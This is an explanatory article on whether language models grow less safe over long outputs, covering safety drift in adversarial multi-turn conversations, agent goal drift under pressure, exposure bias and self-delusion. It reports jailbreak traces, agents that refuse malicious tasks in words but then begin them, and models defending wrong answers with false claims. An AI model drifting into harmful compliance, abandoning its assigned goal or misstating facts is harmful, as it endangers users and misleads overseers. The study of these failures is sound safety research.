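# Does conditioning on its own text make a language model less safe over long outputs?

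## What self-conditioning and safety drift are, and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next one. Self-conditioning is the influence of this earlier output on what the model generates next. Safety drift occurs when a model refuses harmful requests less often, or adheres less closely to stated values or goals, as an output or interaction grows longer.

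Most safety tests check a single reply to a single prompt, but people often talk to chatbots for hours. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. If a user brings up suicidal plans early in a chat, ChatGPT may respond as intended and suggest a hotline, yet much later in the same chat it may give an answer that violates OpenAI's safeguards. By then the conversation contains a lot of ChatGPT's own text, which may have contributed to the failure.

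### Generation one token at a time

Given a prompt x, an autoregressive model (one that generates each token from all the earlier ones) assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either by sampling or by taking the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole response y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is a product with one factor per token:

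P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so only the growing text distinguishes one step from the next. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked garage, and the model begins to decline. With invented figures, the first steps might look like this:

| Input to the model | Next token | Probability |
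|---|---|---|
| the prompt | I | 0.90 |
| the prompt, then "I" | can't | 0.95 |
| the prompt, then "I can't" | help | 0.96 |

The response opens with "I can't help" with probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.82. The first factor depends only on the prompt, but from the second row on, the input also includes a prefix, the part of the response already generated.

Now suppose the first token drawn is "Sure", which had a probability of, say, 0.04. The prompt hasn't changed, but every later factor is now conditional on a response that starts with "Sure". The next tokens could still be "but I can't help with that", which would be a recovery, meaning a return to safe output after a bad prefix. They could also begin a set of instructions. If the chance of declining has dropped from 0.9 to 0.2, that one unlucky draw caused the drop. The chain rule doesn't require such a drop. It allows each token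 to depend on the earlier ones but doesn't specify how strongly or in which direction, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusal

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. They use teacher forcing, which means that at each position the model receives the true earlier tokens of the reference text rather than its own predictions, and is trained to put more probability on the true next token. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, call this the "implicit standard" for transformer language models. It is also computationally efficient, because all the inputs exist in advance and every position can be processed in parallel. During generation there is no reference text, so the model conditions on the tokens it has already produced. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*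 (2024) treats training-time and inference-time prediction as two separate modes. The mismatch between them is called exposure bias.

After pretraining, a model reproduces the patterns in its data, including toxic ones. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same loss as pretraining to instructions paired with desired responses, as the primer *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. To teach refusal, developers mix in harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when these pairs make up roughly 5% of the training examples, the model responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. A further stage usually follows, in which the model generates responses, a reward model built from human preferences scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Unlike the earlier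 stages, this one trains the model on its own text.

A model can respond safely without refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI stopped training models to either comply or refuse, and instead rewarded them for being as helpful as possible within safety limits, so a partial or high-level answer can also count as safe. A falling refusal rate may therefore not mean that a model is becoming less safe, and recent studies tend to count safe responses instead of refusals.

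### One response, a conversation, an agent run

"Long output" covers three rather different situations.

The simplest case is one long response, where the prompt stays fixed and the model writes everything after it. Most measurements of this case concern facts. *Know When To Stop* (2024) found that several versions of the LLaMa2 model tend to state correct facts first and incorrect ones later. For safety, *HarmThoughts* (2026) provides 1,018 reasoning traces (the intermediate text that some models generate before an answer) and labels each sentence using a set of 16 behaviours. A reader can follow a trace from neutral deliberation, through an acknowledgement that the request is unsafe, to carrying it out. All the traces come from successful jailbreaks, which are attacks that got past the model's safety training, so they can show where in a trace the model starts to carry out the request,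 but not how often this happens.

In a conversation, the model conditions on the user's text as well as its own. At the twentieth turn, its input contains twenty user messages and nineteen of its own replies, and the user wrote most of those messages in response to the replies.

An agent run adds a third kind of text. The model works in a loop with tools, and each step records the model's plan or action and the tool's output. The usual worry is goal drift, an agent's departure from the goal it had at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, placed agents in a simulated investment firm with a goal such as minimising the portfolio's carbon emissions, then fed them emails and news articles that favoured profit. They scored drift as the drop in goal-aligned investment between a run without pressure and a run with it. An agent that puts 80% of its available budget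 into goal-aligned stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure has a goal drift of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. With a plainly worded profit goal and pressure to cut emissions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Those models date from 2024, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer agents mostly resist such pressure, though they often drift when they take over a run from a weaker agent that has already drifted.

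*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" for a narrower failure, in which an agent refuses a malicious task in text but then starts on it in later steps, often with an innocuous action such as inspecting a file. Counting only refusals would score that run as safe, so an agent's text and actions need to be scored separately.

### The drift curve

The common measure across these settings is S(t), the share of responses at position t that a judge labels safe, where t counts tokens, turns or steps. For an agent, S(t) can instead be the share of actions that serve the assigned goal. Safety drift means that S(t) falls as t rises.

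Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, plotted such a curve for three open-weight models and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapon construction. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply. The share of replies labelled safe ranged from 85% to 100% for the first reply, 38% to 61% for the sixth, and 15% to 44% for the fifty-first. Much of the decline came early. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, the rate fell from 90% to 46% by the sixth reply and to 28% by the fifty-first. With only two prompts and one automated judge, the study cannot show how common such declines are, but it does show that a safe first reply is a poor predictor of safety fifty replies later.

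It matters that S(t) is a rate at each position, because a cumulative measure, such as the share of conversations with no unsafe reply so far, can fall steeply without any drift, just because longer conversations offer more chances to fail. If each reply is independently safe with probability 0.99, the chance that fifty replies are all safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form for tasks of many steps. If step accuracy is a constant p, the number of steps a model completes without error with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and s = 0.5.

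Drift can also be measured by comparing whole probability distributions. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) computed the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, zero when they are equal) at each turn between the model under study and a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same history and the original goal. In rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, the divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the goal lowered that level. This is evidence that drift does not always keep growing. It is weaker evidence about safety, partly because the tasks tested instructions and user goals. The divergence also would not rise if the same history pulled both models off course in the same way, and the level at which it stabilizes may itself be bad.

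### What a falling curve leaves open

If S(t) falls, the cause could be the longer context, the user's added messages or the model's own added replies, since all three grow together. Salmani and Lewis say that their experiment does not separate these changes. They did find a suggestive pattern after the first fifteen or twenty exchanges, when at least half of the simulated user's messages tended to count as safe by the classifier's standard but the model's replies kept getting worse. The harmfulness of the latest message therefore cannot fully explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis point out that a mild-looking message can still pursue the old request through indirect wording, and the user's earlier messages also stay in the context.

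The difficulty of the test may also change with position. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers requests that look ordinary alone but become dangerous in light of something the user said much earlier. After new training, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These are relative gains, and OpenAI does not report how safety varies with position. The failures also come from using the earlier conversation too little, which is almost the opposite of being overly influenced by it.

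Factual accuracy can fall as an output gets longer for reasons other than the model's earlier errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies and found that the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Planting false facts in the first sentence barely affected the accuracy of the rest. They concluded that accuracy fell mostly because the model had used up the facts it could state reliably.

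For safety drift, there are two rival explanations that do not need self-conditioning:

- A long context weakens the effect of safety training by its sheer length, whatever it contains.
- Other people's words cause the decline, through repetition, argument or emotional pressure.

Three accounts give the model's own text a causal role:

- On the exposure-bias account, training on reference text leaves the model poorly fitted to prefixes that contain its own mistakes, so one mistake makes the next more likely.
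- On the inference account, the model's earlier text works as evidence about what kind of speaker is producing it, so a concession makes further concessions more probable.
- On the shallow-training account, safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, and little remains to stop a response that has got past them.

### Changing only the model's own words

To isolate self-conditioning, an experimenter has to hold the prompt, the other party's messages and the length fixed, and vary only the content of the model's earlier output. Take a recorded conversation of twenty turns. Keep every user message, and prepare two sets of assistant replies of equal length, one in which the assistant declines throughout and one in which it gives way bit by bit. Then end both versions with the same harmful request and sample many responses. The effect of the model's own words at that turn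 is

S(t | same user messages, safe replies) − S(t | same user messages, unsafe replies).

If the two rates are equal, the earlier concessions made no difference. Any decline from the first turn that remains with safe replies in place must have another cause, such as length or the user's messages.

Sinha and colleagues ran a controlled version of this test using arithmetic. They had models keep a running total over many turns, replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. The user's messages only named the next numbers to look up, so social pressure played no part. They use "self-conditioning" narrowly, to mean that past errors make new errors more likely.

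Self-conditioning is harder to measure in conversations. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded user messages but replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In a second version, they repeated the word to match each reply's original length. The repetition controls for length but fills the context with text that no normal conversation contains. Replaying fixed messages is also a limitation, since a real user might have responded differently to a different reply. Li and colleagues measured success at tasks such as coding and database queries, so a safety version would need harmful requests and a safety judge.

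Nineteen refusals in a row could themselves push the twentieth reply towards refusal. A gap between the safe and unsafe versions might therefore come from refusals reinforcing refusal as much as from concessions weakening it, and only a third version with neutral replies can separate the two effects. Text that an experimenter inserts in the assistant's place is also not quite the model's own, since the model might never have generated it. Even a clear positive result would not distinguish between the exposure-bias, inference and shallow-training accounts, because each predicts that a bad prefix makes bad output more likely. The accounts differ over why this happens, and therefore over which kind of training should help.

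## The exposure-bias account: models meet text they were never trained on

Under teacher forcing, a model never trains on prefixes that contain its own mistakes. When it generates text, its first mistake creates a prefix unlike those in its training data. Its predictions are less reliable after such a prefix, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the next prefix even further from the training data. According to the exposure-bias account, long outputs get worse because of this loop.

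The loop occurs only if the model's own text differs from its training text and this difference raises its error rate. Researchers have disputed how far either condition holds.

### From racing games to text

The argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation and the expert's response as an ordinary training example. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks supervised learning's assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution, because the learner's own actions determine which situations it meets next. One of their test problems was a 3D racing game, where a program that copies a driver who never leaves the middle of the road would have no examples of how to get back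 from the grass.

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues applied the same reasoning to neural networks that generate text. They argued that early mistakes can grow quickly because the model may be in a part of its state space that it never visited in training. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the model's own predictions into its training input.

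Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They described it as one of two faults in standard training. The other is that the loss scores one word at a time, while users care about the whole output. Their method addressed both faults at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reducing exposure bias. The same is true of many later remedies.

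These papers used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, but the argument depends on where the training prefixes come from, so it also applies to any autoregressive model trained by teacher forcing.

### How one mistake can cost T² errors

Suppose a task has T steps, and on reference prefixes the model makes a mistake at an average rate of e per step. Ross and Bagnell's theorem limits the expected number of extra mistakes when the model runs on its own output. The reasoning takes four steps:

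1. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_T be the chances of a mistake at each step when everything before it is correct. Their average is e, so they add up to eT.
2. Until the first mistake, the model's prefix is the same as the reference prefix. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e_t.
3. In the worst case the model never recovers and gets every later step wrong. One first mistake then costs at most T mistakes in total.
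4. The expected total is at most e₁T + e₂T + … + e_T·T, which equals eT².

If one mistake doesn't make others more likely, the expected total is eT. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes, compared with 0.001 × 100² = 10 in the worst case.

The total reaches 10 only when all the risk is in the first step, as a 10% chance of a mistake that ruins all 100 tokens. If the risk is an even 0.001 per step, a later first mistake ruins fewer tokens, and the worst case is about eT(T + 1)/2, or 5. That 5 is an average across outputs. About 90% of them (0.999¹⁰⁰) would contain no mistake, and the rest would go wrong at some point and stay wrong.

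Quadratic growth can really happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2.

This formula describes, for example, a model that has two symbols and should repeat the same one forever. At each step it copies its previous symbol, but with probability e it switches to the other. On a correct prefix it errs only at rate e. But after an accidental switch, it keeps copying the wrong symbol until it switches back by accident. For e = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

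A model can't make more than T mistakes in T steps, so the theorem's bound of eT² is uninformative once it exceeds T. This happens when T is greater than 1/e, which is 1,000 tokens at e = 0.001. For longer outputs, the theorem is compatible with collapse but doesn't predict it.

Ross and colleagues prove a smaller bound, uTe, for cases where mistakes can be repaired. Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If an expert could always repair the damage within five steps, then u = 5, and the bound for the example is 0.5 instead of 10. However, e in this version is the error rate on the model's own prefixes, so the model itself must be accurate on text that contains its mistakes, even if a skilled writer could rescue that text. DAgger, the training method in the same paper, aims to make the model accurate on such text.

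### Measuring the excess in language models

A direct test is to give a model the true earlier words while it generates and see how much it improves. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) did this with translation systems in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, scoring each half of a sentence by its overlap with a reference translation. In English-to-Chinese translation, the true earlier words raised the first half's score by 1.70 points and the second half's by 2.64. The larger gain in the second half shows that errors spread.

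Spreading errors don't account for the whole decline, though. In English-to-German translation, the second half still scored lower than the first when the model was given true prefixes (8.36 against 9.43). Wu and colleagues also trained models that write sentences from right to left. If spreading errors were the main cause, these models should have done better on the end of the sentence, which they write first. In German-to-English translation, they scored 7.83 on the end and 9.41 on the beginning. In Japanese, the end of the sentence was more accurate in either direction. Wu and colleagues concluded that the structure of the language matters more and that earlier work had overstated error propagation. Zhao and colleagues' biographies are a later example of a decline that can be mistaken for error propagation, since accuracy fell mostly because the model ran out of facts it knew well.

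Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, turned the imitation-learning bound into a measurement. They first showed that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the source of the training text is the expert. They then compared two totals over the first l tokens:

- R(l) is the total divergence between the expert's next-token distribution and the model's, measured along text that the model generated.
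- l·ε(l) is the same total measured along reference text, where ε(l) is the average divergence per token.

The excess error is the percentage by which the first total exceeds the second:

excess = 100 × (R(l) − l·ε(l)) / (l·ε(l)).

If the reference total is 50 and the total on the model's own text is 80, the excess is 60%. If the model's own text didn't raise the total, the excess would be zero. Arora and colleagues also divided R(l) by ε(l). This ratio grows in proportion to l if errors don't accumulate.

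They tested the smallest GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019, on 20,000 Wikipedia passages. The model received 50 tokens and continued to a length of up to 512. A copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia stood in for the expert. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, and the excess grew almost linearly. Its size depended heavily on how the software picked each token:

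| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search (keeps five candidate texts) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with extra randomness | 25% | 0.16 |

GPT-2 could get stuck in a loop when it always chose the most probable token. In one continuation it wrote again and again that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, was a poor indicator of this problem. It correlated almost perfectly with the error per token on reference text (0.9997) but only weakly with the error on generated text (0.40), because it is computed with prefixes from reference text rather than the model's own output.

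This is the best evidence that exposure bias is real, but the effect is far smaller than the worst case. Over 512 tokens, the quadratic bound would allow about 51,000% excess error, while GPT-2's was at most 70%. Changing the decoding method but not the weights removed more than half of that excess, so training isn't the only cause.

Researchers now use similar measurements on small "student" models that learn to imitate larger "teachers". *DistillLens* (2026) adopts Arora and colleagues' measure, and *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) finds that in a model for images and text, the gap between error on reference text and error on generated text widens with length. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports exposure bias in a student built on Qwen3-4B, but it also finds that on text the student wrote, the teacher was consistently less confident than the student in the student's next token.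 Such text is unfamiliar to the teacher too, so part of a measured gap may come from the teacher's own errors. Arora and colleagues' stand-in expert has the same weakness.

### A constant error rate is a different argument

People often confuse exposure bias with a simpler argument that Yann LeCun popularised in 2023. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all T tokens are right is p^T. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument with a 1% error rate per token, which leaves a 100-token output entirely correct only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

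This arithmetic does not involve exposure bias. The error rate is the same at token 100 as at token 1, and the arithmetic would also apply to a model trained extensively on its own mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is only eT. The success rate falls only because it is a cumulative measure, in which one mistake fails the whole output. The drift curve S(t) stays flat, whereas exposure bias would make it fall.

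Arbuzov and colleagues argue that even the p^T calculation is too pessimistic, because tokens differ in importance. They separate k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, from the rest of an n-token output:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

Local grammar and the text so far nearly determine the other tokens, so their error rate, e_non, approaches zero as the context grows. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context.

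If every token counts equally and the error rate is 1%, the chance that a 1,000-token output is fully correct is about 0.00004. If only 90 tokens matter and the rest are always right, the chance is 0.40. But if key tokens remain a fixed 9% of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length. The more hopeful conclusion holds only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the output length, n, or stops growing. If k stops at 20, the chance of success stays at about 0.82 however long the output gets. Arbuzov and colleagues present this slower growth as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

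Their account also allows for lasting damage. They suggest that a mistake on a key token moves the language model into a different region of meaning, after which it writes fluent text that agrees with the mistake. This is still self-conditioning, but it comes from a few mistakes rather than a steady build-up of many small ones.

### Does teacher forcing have to cause this?

Schmidt (2019) objected in *Generalization in Generation* that nobody had separated exposure bias from ordinary model error. Researchers would introduce a remedy, see a slightly better test score and credit it to reduced exposure bias, although almost any improvement to a model could raise the score. Bengio and colleagues had themselves said they couldn't tell whether scheduled sampling improved their parsing results by helping with the mismatch or with overfitting.

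Schmidt's deeper point is that teacher forcing follows directly from maximum-likelihood training and the chain rule. A sufficiently large model can match the training distribution exactly under teacher forcing. Text sampled from it would then be distributed like the reference text, so there would be no mismatch. On this view, exposure bias is a failure to generalise, and a model that generalises better should have less of it. Arora and colleagues' measure addresses the first complaint because it subtracts the error the model makes on reference text. It doesn't address the point about generalisation, and GPT-2 is a poor guide to how well current models generalise.

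Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the quadratic bound itself. The original theorem takes e as given. Foster and colleagues ask how small e will be after training on n complete sequences with the log loss, which is the standard loss for language models. Minimising it amounts to fitting the probability of whole sequences, so it controls the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. Until the first departure the two have written the same thing, so this chance is the same whether the expert or the model does the writing. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the shortfall in performance is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

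8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total score and |Π| is the number of candidate models. The length T doesn't appear. If every step earns up to one point, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly.

The two theorems are compatible. If training holds the chance of any departure in a whole sequence at 10%, then e is about 0.001 for sequences of 100 steps and 0.0001 for sequences of 1,000. The old bound, eT², is then 10 for the shorter sequences and 100 for the longer ones. It grows tenfold when the sequence is ten times as long, whereas it would grow a hundredfold if e stayed fixed.

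Foster and colleagues' result depends on several conditions. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. The set of candidate models must contain the expert, and nobody can show that it does for a model of human writing. If it doesn't, dependence on length can return, depending on how one measures the misfit. The expert must also be deterministic, but people continue the same text in many ways. For a random expert, when every step counts, Foster and colleagues prove that a learner may need a number of training sequences that grows with T². This holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in situations the learner reached by itself.

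In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the shortfall. The results were less clear in a small language task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings also require a more capable model. So teacher forcing does not necessarily make errors compound quadratically, and how much they compound in a particular language model has to be determined by experiment.

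### Planting an error and watching for recovery

Several groups have inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning and let it continue. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. A separate model then corrupted this opening, for example by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model finished the solution. In a second version, every model continued the same corrupted openings, which another model had written. These are the percentages of grade-school problems that five of the models solved:

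| Model | No error planted | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

A single early error can do great harm, but for most models it mattered little whether they or another model had written the opening. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, another model's opening should have done more harm than the model's own. QwQ, one of two models in the study trained to reason at length, is the exception that fits the exposure-bias account, because it seldom began its usual self-checking when it had to continue in another model's style. R1, the other such model, recovered almost completely from both kinds of opening.

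Jia and Mu (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school maths, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high, since human annotators disagreed with many of the error labels on those tasks. In a cleaner comparison that used only numerical errors, the rate rose from 3.9% on grade-school maths to 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic.

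Errors spread mainly near the limit of the model's competence, which exposure bias alone doesn't predict. A wrong number is about as unfamiliar in an easy problem as in a hard one, yet the model doesn't follow it when it can find the answer without the corrupted step. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker than Gemma on these three tests and followed errors more often on all of them. A small model distilled from R1 followed them in 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, which Jia and Mu attribute to its reasoning-focused training.

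The two studies got very different results on easy maths. In Silver and colleagues' study, Gemma 2 27B solved only 12% of the problems after an error in the opening of its own answer. In Jia and Mu's study, the smaller Gemma-2-9B avoided a wrong answer about 96% of the time. Silver and colleagues' errors came near the start and could alter the meaning of the problem, while Jia and Mu changed one number or operator at various points and kept only problems that the model had already solved. Neither study shows which of these differences matters. Recovery evidently depends a great deal on how the experimenter plants the error, so neither figure measures how often a model recovers from its own errors.

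Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, started from natural errors instead. They collected 111 answers that contained a false statement followed by further claims, replaced the first false statement and let the model continue. Substituting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different false fact reduced it about as much, so the original mistake influenced what followed, but the improvement can't have come from the prefix becoming true. When asked separately, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. Most of the first errors therefore reflected missing knowledge, which training on bad prefixes would not supply.

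### From more errors to less safe

Even where errors do compound, the account predicts worse behaviour in general, not harmful compliance in particular. Suppose a model has already written three steps of instructions for getting into a neighbour's locked garage. If this prefix is unfamiliar, the model might repeat itself, become incoherent, give a fourth step that doesn't work or refuse to continue. GPT-2's loop about the blockade is a typical result of compounding error, and it is harmless. Writing a clear and accurate fourth step requires competence, which an unfamiliar prefix should impair.

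Treating a failure to refuse as an error doesn't close the gap, because the bound counts departures from the reference response in any direction. The same process should also produce needless refusals in a long harmless conversation.

The account therefore also has to assume that unfamiliar prefixes weaken safe behaviour more than they weaken ability. One possible reason is that refusal examples typically pair a harmful prompt with a response that declines from the start, so this stage of training rarely includes half-finished harmful answers. Pretraining does include similar text, and in it a third step is usually followed by a fourth. The model would then be competent at continuing the text but have no practice at stopping. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what different stages of training taught the model, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics of compounding error.

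The premise that models are never trained on their own text is also less true of current assistants, because reinforcement learning trains them on text they wrote themselves, including many of their own mistakes. Some text may still be unfamiliar because training rollouts rarely reach it, such as a conversation that has reached its fiftieth reply and has been going wrong since the third. Much of that text comes from the user, so if its unfamiliarity makes the model less safe, the model's own words are not specifically the cause.

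If exposure bias drives safety drift, accuracy and coherence should decline along with safety, and needless refusals should become more common. Exposure bias would not explain a model that grows steadily more willing to help with harmful requests while its answers stay fluent and correct. Silver and colleagues suggest planting misaligned text in a model's response to see whether it recovers, but their experiments, like the others described here, measured only whether the answers were right.

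## The inference account: models read their own text as evidence

The inference account attributes drift to accurate prediction of familiar kinds of text, whereas the exposure-bias account attributes it to text unlike any in the model's training data. Most writing is consistent from one sentence to the next, and someone who has written the first half of a set of instructions usually writes the second. A concession in a model's own reply therefore makes another concession more probable, just as it would if the model were predicting a conversation between two strangers.

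If the inference account is right, a drifting model should stay fluent and competent, because it is continuing a kind of text it learned in training. The account therefore fits harmful compliance better than exposure bias does. It also shouldn't matter much who wrote the earlier text, which is roughly what Silver and colleagues found for most models when they planted errors in maths solutions.

### Mistaking an action for an observation

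It is sound for a model to infer something about a writer from a text that someone else wrote. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain what goes wrong when a model draws such inferences from its own output. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the recordings leave out what the expert was told.

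After seeing the expert open box 1, the model can correctly predict the prize with certainty. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks box 1 with probability ½, conditions on that choice as though the expert had made it, and again predicts the prize with certainty, even though the true chance is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Let θ be the hidden location of the prize, a the chosen box and o what the box turns out to contain. Treating the choice as an observation gives

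P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) · P(a | θ′) · P(o | θ′, a).

But the model chose without knowing θ, so its choice carries no information about θ. The correct posterior leaves out the factor P(a | θ):

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) · P(o | θ′, a).

The notation do(a), from causal inference, marks a as an intervention, a value set by something outside the usual process. Before anyone looks in the box there is no o, so its factor drops out. The first formula then puts all the probability on the chosen box, while the second leaves each location at ½ but still lets the model learn from what it finds inside.

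The mistake can also reinforce itself. In another of their examples, a gambling machine has five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the model counts the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so the model doubles the odds it gives arm 3 even though it lost. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled that arm 19 times. With interventions, it ended on the best arm in all three.

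For a language model, the hidden variable can be anything that the writers of the training text knew and the model doesn't. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Because people who name an author in writing usually know who it was, the model then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and its later sentences build on it.

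A larger model or more of the same data would not solve this, because the model in the prize example already predicts its training data as well as anyone could without knowing θ. So Schmidt's argument that better generalisation should reduce exposure bias does not apply here. According to Ortega and colleagues, the error is small when the rest of the context already reveals the hidden variable and large when the context is ambiguous.

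Douglas and colleagues used a simulated padlock to show that training a model on its own actions can reduce self-delusion. A small transformer learned from experts who set 15 switches to a secret code. Ten positions were the same in every game, and the other five varied and were known only to the experts. The trained model predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses at those five, because the lock had always opened for the experts in its data. The KL divergence between its predictions and the true outcomes was 1.39. Further training on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, reduced this to 0.18. The model had stopped treating its guesses as evidence, although its accuracy at opening the lock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Reinforcement learning also trains assistants partly on their own actions, so they may be less prone to self-delusion than purely pretrained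 models.

Douglas and colleagues add that the hidden variable can be the agent itself. They describe a card game in which three diamonds in a row always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random and then has to act like a winner. It opens with a heart two-thirds of the time, because random players who open with a diamond seldom draw two more. The model itself would always follow a first diamond with two more, but it chooses its first card as if a much worse player were going to choose the rest.

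### Snowballing false claims

An early experiment with chatbots found errors that look like self-delusion. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three topics: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator meets two conditions, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. In more than 95% of its answers, each model said yes or no before working through the problem. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly.

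The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. In fresh sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Missing knowledge can't easily explain these errors, and neither can exposure bias, since "No" is one of the most familiar ways to begin an answer. In ordinary writing, people explain "No, it isn't prime" by giving a factor, so the models gave one. Sadi and colleagues found that the first false statement in an answer usually did reflect missing knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues were studying the claims that come after it.

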